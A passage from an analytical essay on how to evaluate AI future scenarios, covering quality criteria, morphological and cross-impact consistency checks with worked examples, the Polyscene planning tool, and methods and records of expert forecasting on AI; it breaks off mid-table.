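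Usefulness is perhaps the hardest to measure, even though it is what governments want. Gall, Vallet and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures*, list three obstacles. Over a long period, many things besides the scenario affect a decision. Companies keep much of their scenario work confidential. Planners who learned from the exercise may have changed jobs before anyone can study the effect.

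### The criteria in use

No standard list of criteria exists. Gall and colleagues collect several from earlier work, including consistency, usefulness for decisions, distinctness, simplicity and transparency. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal trained people in a technique from intelligence analysis and asked them to write scenarios covering the next six months. They examined the scenarios for completeness, relevance, plausibility, coherence and transparency. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) added creativity, arguing that a good scenario for crisis managers requires imagination as well as critical thinking.

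The literature is often vague about how to show that a scenario meets a criterion. For AI scenarios, suitable evidence might look like this:

| Criterion | Meaning | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The events could happen | Experts who disagree about AI can each give a mechanism or past parallel for every major step |
| Consistency | The parts can all hold together | A systematic comparison of the assumptions finds no contradictions |
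| Relevance | The scenario bears on a real decision | Officials can name a choice they face whose results depend on the events described |
| Novelty | The scenario adds something users had not considered | Users wrote down their expectations beforehand and had missed it |
| Difference | The scenarios in a set are real alternatives | The same policy has clearly different results in each |

How much each criterion matters depends on what the scenarios are for. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues argue that a scenario's quality should be defined relative to its function, and they distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. In a set of scenarios for testing policies, the most important criterion is that the scenarios differ from one another. A single scenario like *Plan A*, which recommends a path, cannot meet that criterion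 alone, and readers should not expect it to.

The criteria can also conflict. A scenario that surprises officials will often seem implausible to them, so a team that removes everything its readers doubt may end up with scenarios that only repeat what those readers already expected. The number of scenarios also involves a compromise. Gall and colleagues warn that two scenarios encourage either-or thinking and that twenty are too many to work with.

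Curnin and colleagues also checked whether different raters would score scenarios alike. If they don't, a score mostly reflects who gave it. But raters who share an outlook could agree perfectly and still give high scores to a scenario that misses what matters. A scoring method therefore needs agreement between raters, but that agreement isn't evidence about the future.

### RAND's diagnosis

Sarma and colleagues find that most of the usual ways to check forecasts of AGI are missing or weak. No forecast of its arrival has reached its predicted date, so nobody can score forecasters on that question yet. A forecaster who does well on precise, short-term questions, such as whether a model will reach a given test score next year, may still do badly on vague questions about the distant future.

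The field also has few independent modellers. Single teams or individuals usually produce the influential models, and as of early 2026 outsiders had not systematically tried to reproduce the results, check the code for errors or vary the assumptions. Weather forecasting, by comparison, has competing research groups and has been refined for decades.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, quickly become less useful as early evidence for a scenario. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts at around 90%. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test could barely distinguish between them. Researchers also found that GPT-4 could correctly guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. A scenario's predicted benchmark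 scores could therefore come true even if the models lack the ability that the scores are supposed to measure.

Sarma and colleagues still consider some signals more robust than others:

| Robustness | Signals |
|---|---|
| High | Growth in computing power; capital investment; the shift of forecasts towards earlier dates |
| Medium | Continuation of scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it |
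| Low | Specific dates for AGI; forecasts of economic impact |

The ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts when AGI will arrive. Even by that standard, the high rating for the shift in forecasts seems generous. Surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, but the same review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. If everyone is reacting to the same new models, the three shifts are weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. Investment is similarly limited because it shows what investors believe. Computing power is the firmest of the three signals, but it is only an input. *AI 2027* needs evidence of every grade, from the growth of data centres at the top of the table to the date of superintelligence at the bottom.

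Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the review, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. RAND discloses this, as traceability requires. But the review also recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and those organisations include the developers of all three models. Readers can easily check the factual claims against their sources, but they cannot tell how far the models shaped the robustness ratings, which are judgements.

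### How other fields argue for their models

Nuclear-waste storage is a close parallel, because a repository must contain its waste for far longer than anyone can observe it. For the proposed site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, analysts at Sandia National Laboratories suggested comparing model results with laboratory tests, with tests in the rock itself, and with *natural analogues*, places where a similar process has occurred naturally for a very long time. They conceded that nobody can ever validate such a model, and redefined validation as "a process of building confidence in models".

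Oreskes and colleagues found this statement almost incomprehensible. They also objected to the analysts' proposed standard that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations. That standard leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. The analysts considered it wasteful to test a model under conditions that did not matter for compliance. Oreskes and colleagues replied that varied tests are especially valuable, because a model that succeeds in unfamiliar conditions is more likely to rest on a sound understanding, and a failure shows where the model's limits are.

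AI scenarios have rough equivalents of all three tests: controlled experiments with AI agents, measurements inside AI companies, and historical analogues such as electrification. These give weaker support than the geological tests do. The chemistry that moves uranium through rock in an old ore deposit will also operate in a repository, but nobody knows of any laws that govern both the spread of electric motors and the automation of research.

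Parker describes a more encouraging example from water management in the Netherlands, a 2014 study by Haasnoot and colleagues, who needed a model to compare policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They could not test the model directly, since at most one of their climate scenarios will occur. Instead they checked whether it contained the relevant variables and ran fast enough to explore many policies. They also checked whether, for past years, it correctly placed lake levels above or below the point at which serious damage begins. Finally, they changed the dikes in the model and asked whether experts and local stakeholders found the resulting reduction in flood damage plausible.

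AI modellers could copy that last test by, for example, changing an assumption about chip exports and showing the results to people who disagree about the policy. They should also note Parker's criticism that Haasnoot and colleagues answered yes to each of their questions and concluded that the model was adequate without explaining why those answers were enough.

Nuclear war scenarios are harder to validate because so much depends on what governments choose to do. Physicists can compare calculations of blast and fallout with measurements from weapons tests, but analysts still rely on scenarios and war games to study government decisions, as they did in Kahn's day. Similarly, the chip production forecasts in a scenario like *AI 2027* can draw on decades of data, but the choice between its two endings depends on what a few people would do during a race without precedent.

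## Internal consistency

An analyst can check whether the assumptions within each of the two endings of *AI 2027* fit together, even though nobody can say in advance which ending the people in charge would choose. Scenario writers usually do this by rereading a draft and looking for contradictions, which works for a handful of assumptions. But nine yes/no questions about the future of AI have 512 possible sets of answers, and some conflicts appear only when three answers are considered together.

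### Striking out combinations

Morphological analysis is a systematic way to check scenarios for internal consistency. Analysts list the most important uncertain factors, give each a few possible states, and write out every combination of one state per factor. They then remove the combinations whose states cannot coexist and build scenarios from the rest.

Teams checking scenarios for consistency rarely have to look at whole combinations of factors. If a state of one yes/no factor is incompatible with a state of another, ruling out that pair removes a quarter of all combinations. Nine yes/no factors have only 144 pairs of states to check, which a team can go through one by one.

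Some teams grade the pairs rather than pass or fail them. For *Sociotechnical imaginaries of a secure future*, a study of policing and security, researchers rated each pair of states from 1 (total inconsistency) to 5 (strong mutual support), first separately and then by consensus. They thought it unlikely that innovation would be slow while security authorities adopted new technologies. Their guess is reasonable, but the two states don't contradict each other, because police forces could be buying equipment developed years earlier.

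Analysts may exclude a combination of states for different reasons. A logical exclusion removes a combination whose states contradict each other by definition. An empirical exclusion removes one whose states the analysts believe do not occur together, though they may be mistaken. An editorial exclusion removes a combination that could well happen but that the writers find less useful. Published methods often group all three under "consistency".

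### How the Centre selected its scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis to select the scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. It began with 25 parameters (though its published tables list only 22) that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign a treaty. It then kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. For example, it dropped public backlash because backlash matters mainly by making an international agreement or a halt more likely, and it dropped job losses because they largely depend on how autonomous AI systems are.

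Each of the nine became a yes/no question:

| Parameter | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated research | AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
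| Alignment | A known method ensures that AI shares its developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Open models | The public can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Rivalry | The American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to win an AI race |
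| Agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts advanced AI |

Nine yes/no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre published four exclusions:

| Combination struck out | The Centre's reason | Kind of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | The two leads cannot both exist without an agreement | Mostly logical |
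| Rivalry, no automated research | Governments would probably not race without the gains from automation | Empirical |
| Open models, no guardrails | Misuse is more relevant to policy | Editorial |
| No automated research, no alignment | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable | Editorial |

The exclusions apply to separate groups of parameters, so the combinations left in each group can be counted separately and multiplied. The front-runner, the narrow lead and the agreement have eight combinations, of which seven remain. Open models and guardrails have four, of which three remain. Automated research, alignment and rivalry have eight, and the two exclusions that apply to them leave five. No exclusion involves useful agents, so both answers remain. The exclusions therefore leave 7 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 210 combinations and remove the other 302.

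The exclusion about the front-runner is the closest to pure logic. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone, it is also a year ahead of the leading Chinese developer, so the American lead cannot be narrow, meaning less than a year. A Chinese front-runner could be an exception, since an American developer that is behind is, strictly speaking, less than a year ahead. The Centre misstates its own definition when explaining this exclusion. It describes a narrow lead as the US being *at least* a year ahead, which an American front-runner would guarantee rather than rule out.

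The exclusion about rivalry rests on an assumption about how governments behave. It may be right, but governments could also start racing because they expect automation. In the Centre's own Arms Race scenario, a state-backed training run in 2027 produces a noticeable leap in automation, so the state gets involved before at least some of the gains. Dropping this exclusion would restore 42 combinations.

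The exclusion of some open-model futures has a more serious problem. The Centre says it left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy. But its published coding excludes open models *without* adequate guardrails, which are the futures it wanted to keep. Both versions leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them differ. The Centre seems to have followed its written explanation, since *Decentralised Mayhem* involves AI-driven cyberattacks. Anyone who repeats the selection from the coding alone would get a different set.

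The exclusion about alignment also has an odd result. For futures in which AI never automates research, the Centre ruled out the answer "no" to the alignment question. Read literally, this means that every remaining future of this kind has a proven method for aligning systems that humans cannot evaluate. If alignment hardly matters in these futures, it would be more natural to ignore the answer to that question.

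The published exclusions also miss at least one likely conflict. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI agents make AI research three times faster but cannot reliably do a routine six-step office task. Most experts would probably reject these combinations, which would leave 126. Of those, 24 contain both an escalating rivalry and a binding agreement. These are harder to judge because an agreement might end the rivalry, and the yes/no answers don't show when each occurred.

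The Centre then used judgement to reduce the remaining combinations to about ten storylines. The team looked for the situations that mattered most to decision-makers and asked whether changing another parameter would alter the lessons. One was an escalating conflict between the US and China, with automated research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. Those three parameter values fit 24 of the 210 combinations. The team did not write separate scenarios for differences in open models or alignment that made no real difference to the decisions at stake. It also left out some distinct futures because it wanted no more than ten scenarios, for readers' convenience.

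An outsider can recount the 210 but cannot rerun this last step, and the Centre does not present its process as a replicable method. The storylines also changed afterwards. The Arms Race scenario originally led to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that rival states might instead settle into a long standoff, so the Centre wrote an ending for each outcome. It also added a new ending to Take-off after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open models. The selection therefore tested an outline of the scenarios, not their final text. It would not catch the mismatch between Take-off's training budgets and its compute curve, because none of the nine questions is about the size of a training run in a given year.

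### Cross-impact balance

Many conflicts in a scenario are too mild for morphological analysis to catch. A country can regulate AI strictly during an arms race, but the race creates constant pressure to relax the rules. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance in 2001 to account for such pressures.

Experts start by scoring how strongly each state of each factor promotes or hinders each state of the others, usually from −3 to +3. An analyst then picks a scenario and, for each factor, adds up the scores that its possible states receive from the rest of the scenario. The scenario is consistent if no factor has another state with a higher total than the one the scenario assumes. If zᵢ is the state of factor i, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the influence of state k of factor i on state l of factor j, the condition is

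Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for every factor j and every state l.

The sign is "greater than or equal to", so ties count as consistent.

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five people who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Tom, for example, gives Helen's opinion more weight than Max's. If Helen agrees and Max disagrees, the influences on Tom favour agreement, so a scenario in which he stays indifferent is inconsistent. Of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of opinions, only two are consistent. In one, everyone is indifferent, and in the other, Nancy and Max agree and the rest disagree. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly, so checking the group two people at a time would miss the connection.

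The same method works on a small, invented AI example. It has three factors with two states each: AI capability grows fast (+1) or slowly (−1), relations between the US and China are a rivalry (+1) or cooperative (−1), and regulation is strict (+1) or lax (−1). Suppose the experts agree on these influences:

| Influence of | on capability | on relations | on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | | +2 | +1 |
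| Relations | +1 | | −2 |
| Regulation | −1 | −1 | |

Fast progress strongly promotes rivalry and creates some demand for strict rules. Rivalry speeds up progress and strongly discourages regulation. Strict regulation slows progress and makes cooperation easier. The opposite states have the opposite effects.

To find the push on a factor, the analyst multiplies each influence on it by the state of the factor exerting that influence, then adds the results. In a scenario with fast progress (+1), rivalry (+1) and lax regulation (−1), the push on capability is (+1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = +2, towards fast. The push on relations is (+2 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = +3, towards rivalry. The push on regulation is (+1 × 1) + (−2 × 1) = −1, towards lax. Each push is towards the state the factor is already in, so the scenario is consistent.

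Here are all eight combinations. The last column shows the push on regulation if the experts had scored capability's influence on it at +3 instead of +1:

| Combination | Push on capability | Push on relations | Push on regulation | Push on regulation, with +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, rivalry, strict | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Fast, rivalry, lax | +2 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Fast, cooperation, strict | −2 | +1 | +3 | +5 |
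| Fast, cooperation, lax | 0 | +3 | +3 | +5 |
| Slow, rivalry, strict | 0 | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| Slow, rivalry, lax | +2 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Slow, cooperation, strict | −2 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Slow, cooperation, lax | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

With the original scores, only two combinations remain: fast progress with rivalry and lax regulation, and slow progress with cooperation and strict regulation. Morphological analysis might well have kept all eight, because no two of the states are incompatible.

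Repairing an inconsistent story by hand can easily create new conflicts. Suppose a writer starts with fast progress, cooperation and strict regulation, but the influences within the scenario favour slow progress and rivalry. The writer makes both changes, and the influences then favour cooperation and lax regulation. After the writer makes those changes too, the influences favour strict regulation again. Restoring strict regulation in a third round produces a consistent scenario with slow progress, cooperation and strict regulation. Weimer-Jehle uses this kind of repeated adjustment to search for consistent scenarios.

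The results depend heavily on the scores. If capability's influence on regulation rises to +3, because experts think rapid progress would alarm legislators, both of the original survivors fail. The new survivors are fast progress with rivalry and *strict* regulation, and slow progress with cooperation and *lax* regulation. Both have a push of zero on capability, so they survive only because ties count. With a score of +2, all four of these combinations are consistent. Two experts who differ by two points about one influence would therefore give a government opposite advice about whether strict regulation can survive a race. (How much weight the experts' scores deserve is a separate question.)

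Analysts can at least check how fragile their results are by changing the scores and repeating the calculation. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a more elaborate version that runs many random simulations covering 2025 to 2050. Each simulation produces one pathway, and together they test whether the consistent scenarios hold up when the world departs from the experts' scores.

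### What the method found in the IPCC's storylines

According to *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, researchers have used cross-impact balance in more than 100 studies on subjects including public health and resource management. One of the most useful applications for scenario writers concerned scenarios that other people had published and that governments and scientists were using.

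Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, examined the emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000. They scored the four storylines behind these scenarios for internal consistency, then generated and ranked a very large number of other combinations of the same assumptions. The storylines varied widely in consistency. The IPCC's set also underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

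The IPCC's A1 storyline family included a group of fossil-intensive scenarios, along with a group that relied on other energy sources and a group that balanced both. But anyone who tested a climate policy on the whole set of scenarios would have covered too few of the futures in which emissions are hardest to cut.

Schweizer describes the technique as disaggregation. Experts judge how one development affects another, rather than whether a whole future is consistent. This makes each judgement easier to state and to dispute. The technique doesn't remove the experts' errors, and a ranking of thousands of combinations can look much more objective than the scores it is based on.

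### Polyscene: consistency at every step

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balance both check a set of states at a single point in time, but a scenario is a sequence of events. A consistent final state might be unreachable from the present, or reachable only through a contradictory step. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that generates whole sequences and checks every step.

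Polyscene uses automated planning, the field of computer science that studies how to find sequences of actions. An analyst first describes the actors, what each of them wants, and the events that can occur, including the conditions each event requires and the effects it has. The analyst then chooses the *drivers*, the facts that distinguish one future from another, and sets a budget, which in the published tests is the maximum number of events. Polyscene returns one scenario for each combination of drivers that it can reach within the budget, rather than searching for a route to a goal as an ordinary planning program does.

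Polyscene's worked example is a simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios. A cartel of producers can impose an embargo only while its members cooperate, and the cartel can also split. A program that checked only whether each event was allowed when it happened would accept a story in which the cartel imposes an embargo and then splits, leaving a divided cartel enforcing a joint embargo. The analyst therefore adds a rule that the cartel must stay united throughout an embargo, and Polyscene rejects any sequence that breaks this rule.

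Consistency is only one of Polyscene's requirements for a scenario. Each action must serve the actor's aims, respond to another actor's action, or lead to an action that does either, and the events must connect into one story. The scenario must also change something the user cares about and end differently from what the user expected. In the Shell example, a limit of three events allows 14 sequences, including an empty one, and only two meet every requirement. In one, war breaks out, the importing country resupplies its ally, and the cartel responds with an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. A future with both a war and a divided cartel is also consistent, but it takes four events, so Polyscene does not return it.

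For a larger test, Abdelwahed and colleagues chose six countries and built a picture of their relations on 1 January 2021, mainly from news records and economic data. Polyscene had 65 types of action and a budget of five events. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable outcomes. Polyscene reached eight of them, and five pairs were at war in at least one. Abdelwahed and colleagues then checked which pairs had exchanged strikes by 1 January 2026:

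| Pair | Relations at the start | War in a Polyscene scenario | War by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran and Israel | Hostile | Yes | Yes |
| Iran and the US | Hostile | Yes | Yes |
| Iran and Ukraine | Hostile | Yes | No |
| Russia and Ukraine | Tense | Yes | Yes |
| Russia and the US | Tense | Yes | No |
| Russia and Israel | Tense | No | No |
| China and the US | Tense | No | No |
| The other eight pairs | Neutral | No | No |

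Polyscene found all three wars, with two false alarms. Five random picks from the 15 pairs would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But the starting data had already narrowed the likely candidates to seven hostile or tense pairs, and five random picks from those seven would include all three wars about 29% of the time. Much of the success therefore came from knowing which pairs were already on bad terms.

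Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote the rules and chose the countries after the wars had happened. They tuned the thresholds for reading the news on data from 2020, which helps, but hindsight could still have influenced what they included. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than a standalone test. Scenarios generated now for the next five years would be much stronger evidence.

The stories are also less convincing than the outcomes. In the Russian invasion scenario, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, although Iran is hostile to Ukraine in the starting data. The sequence follows all the program's rules, but few specialists would have written it. In the scenario that contains only a war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, whereas in June 2025 the United States did.

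The same problem appeared in a second test, on disruptions to shipping through the Suez and Panama canals, the Strait of Hormuz and the port of Baltimore. With a budget of five events, Polyscene produced three outcomes for each. Of these 12, three occurred and eight did not. The researchers left out the remaining one, the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal by the *Ever Given*, because they had used it to set their thresholds.

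Polyscene correctly included a future in which container ships avoid the Suez route, as they did from December 2023. In the model, they did so because the canal was blocked, but the real cause was attacks on ships in the Red Sea. The model also had a blockage send ships on a detour around Panama. The real problem there was a drought, and the shipping company Maersk moved cargo across the country by rail, which the model did not include. A government that prepared for the right outcome by planning to clear a blocked canal would have been no better protected against attacks or low water.

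The program also missed the most costly consequence for manufacturers. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because of delays on the Red Sea route. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock, which exceeds the budget of five events. Even a budget of seven produced no new outcomes for Suez. The model counts each late delivery as one event regardless of the length of the delay, so a very long delay does no more damage than a short one.

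### Why a consistent story can still be wrong

In the invented AI example, fast progress with rivalry and lax regulation is consistent, and so is slow progress with cooperation and strict regulation, but at most one of them can be true at any one time. Consistency therefore cannot show which scenario will occur, and even a perfect analysis will usually fail to rule out many false ones. Kosow reports that scenario researchers usually consider consistency necessary but not sufficient for plausibility.

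Whether a scenario must be consistent depends on what consistency means. Kosow notes that some scenario writers take it to mean agreement with historical trends. By that standard, a future in which AI takes over AI research could look inconsistent only because it has no precedent. An analyst using this standard would be assuming the answer to the question that AI scenarios are meant to explore.

Kosow also reports an objection from research on how societies change. In a complex system, an inconsistency may be a sign that change is under way. Fast progress, rivalry and strict regulation may not last together, but a country could still spend several years with all three, and its government would have to make decisions during that time. Cross-impact balance favours the states in which a system settles, so it can leave out the unstable period that matters most to decision-makers.

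Editorial choices can also remove surprises. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* left out futures in which economic and political breakdown spreads across the world, on the grounds that emissions might be low in such a world but people would have more immediate problems than the climate. That was sensible for a report about emissions, but in AI governance the equivalent choice would remove the disasters that many of the scenarios are meant to help prevent.

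Analysts can reduce the risk by keeping combinations that only narrowly fail. Cross-impact balance can identify these because it measures how inconsistent a scenario is, as well as whether it passes. In the invented example, the combination of fast progress, rivalry and strict regulation fails only on regulation, by one point. It would pass if the experts raised capability's influence on regulation from +1 to +2. A team could publish this combination alongside the consistent scenarios and name the score that excluded it. Readers who expect legislators to react more strongly to rapid progress would then know to add it.

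## Expert judgement as evidence

In a cross-impact analysis, a single expert score can determine whether strict regulation survives a race between rival powers in the resulting scenario. Narrative scenarios also rely on expert judgement for their growth rates, dates and political reactions. A government that cannot compare a scenario with outcomes can still examine how the authors collected that judgement and how well similar experts have predicted AI so far.

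### Ways of asking experts

Open review is the simplest method. Authors send a draft to knowledgeable people and revise it using their comments, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did with more than 100 people for *AI 2027*. Reviewers are good at catching factual mistakes and suggesting developments the authors missed. But the authors choose the reviewers and decide which objections to accept.

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s so that senior or talkative people would not dominate a group. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers over several rounds. In an early exercise, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount.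 The highest estimate fell from about a hundred times the lowest in the first round to about twice the lowest in the final round.

Nobody learned whether the final answers were right, because the attack never came. The experts' answers may have moved closer together because they learned from each other's reasons, or because those with unusual answers grew tired of defending them, and the final numbers would look the same in either case.

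Experts do not always agree after discussion. Convergence Analysis describes a tournament on existential risks between specialists and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of forecasting geopolitical events. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading each other. After months of debate, the specialists still gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters of the risk that AI causes human extinction. A planner who averaged the two groups' estimates would get a number that few people in either group believed.

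### Weighting experts with test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model gives experts more weight if they do well on test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has only a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

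The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If pₖ is the expected share of true answers in bin k, sₖ the actual share and N the number of questions, the mismatch is

I = Σₖ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where an empty bin adds zero. The score is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I.

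The *information score* measures how much an expert narrows down the answer, compared with treating every value in a wide background range as equally likely. If rₖ is the share of the background range that lies in bin k, the score for one question is Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ). The expert's information score is the average over the questions, and the expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by this average.

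Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten test questions with a background range of 0 to 100. Both give a median of 50 every time, but Ben is much surer of himself:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Low and high values | 20 and 80 | 45 and 55 |
| True answers in the four bins | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Share of the total weight | 98% | 2% |

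Ben's ranges missed six of the ten answers, when they should have missed about one. His ranges are almost eight times as informative as Anna's, but he gets almost no weight because they miss so often. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score, and a minimum of 0.05 would exclude Ben.

The questions used to test an expert's judgement should resemble the ones the expert will be asked to answer. An engineer who estimates how often a new valve will fail can be tested on the failure records of older valves. No such records exist for superintelligence, so an analyst would have to test experts on chip shipments, benchmark scores or company revenue. Experts who score well on these questions may not be good at forecasting an AI takeoff.

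There is also evidence that questions about AI progress would miss the main source of disagreement among experts. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked experts about the economy and found that they disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less about how fast AI would progress. An expert could therefore predict every benchmark result correctly and still be badly wrong about a scenario's economic effects, which matter most to a finance ministry.

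The same difficulty affects forecasts of automated AI research. METR (2025) ran a small pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters, partly because people who accept the same measurements of AI's research ability disagree about what those measurements imply. Some expect an acceleration that would transform the economy, while others doubt the effects would be that large.

### What AI researchers have predicted

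Without a proper set of test questions, readers have to rely on the general record of AI predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That range suits predictors because it is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember to check.

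A spreadsheet error led Armstrong and Sotala to also report that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people have repeated this finding. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, found the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The 95 predictions still give no reason to trust experts on dates, without showing that expertise is worthless.

Grace has led a series of large surveys of AI researchers. The 2023 survey produced a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, compared with 2164 a year earlier.

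The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to explain. Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to the time companies would need to deploy the technology, but respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat humans at every task should be able to do every job. The researchers surveyed seem to have reacted more to the words "task" and "occupation" than to any difference between the two futures.

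The framing of a question can move the median by 10 to 15 years, even for one definition. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. The second version tends to produce later dates. A median such as 2047 also depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves.

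In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts from several groups, including more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, with later events. The researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. Todd had been more optimistic than most about AI progress, but he had given only a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

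Mathematics is one field, so this does not show that the researchers were equally wrong about every task or occupation. But a planner should not treat 2047 as a cautious estimate just because it came from a large survey of specialists.

### A panel that repeats its questions

A one-off survey cannot show how the same people change their minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A chart that shows only the experts' best guesses therefore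 leaves out their individual uncertainty, and a scenario team that consults only one expert misses the disagreement between experts.

Organisers can also misinterpret answers because of how they worded a question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* initially presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the Institute corrected it after readers objected. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have given the same answer.

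*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives 2050 as its headline date for AGI. This is the experts' median year if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Under the same condition, the experts' forecast gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The panel answered the AGI questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

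This implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, 50% by around 2057, and 60% by 2065. A minister who read only the headline would misjudge the date by about seven years.

The experts' views have changed slightly. The Institute asked panellists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. AI capabilities advanced faster than these ratings changed. When the survey opened, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success, and before it closed, METR had measured another at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026, at the same success rate, would be 3.4 hours.

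The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) covers how the most advanced AI will be distributed and governed in 2035. These foreign policy specialists also disagreed about almost everything except that governments are failing to keep pace, which is a judgement about the present.

### One year of forecasts, scored

The best available test of forecasters on AI covers a single year. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. (*AI 2027*'s authors had their own predictions for the period, which need separate grading.)

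| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
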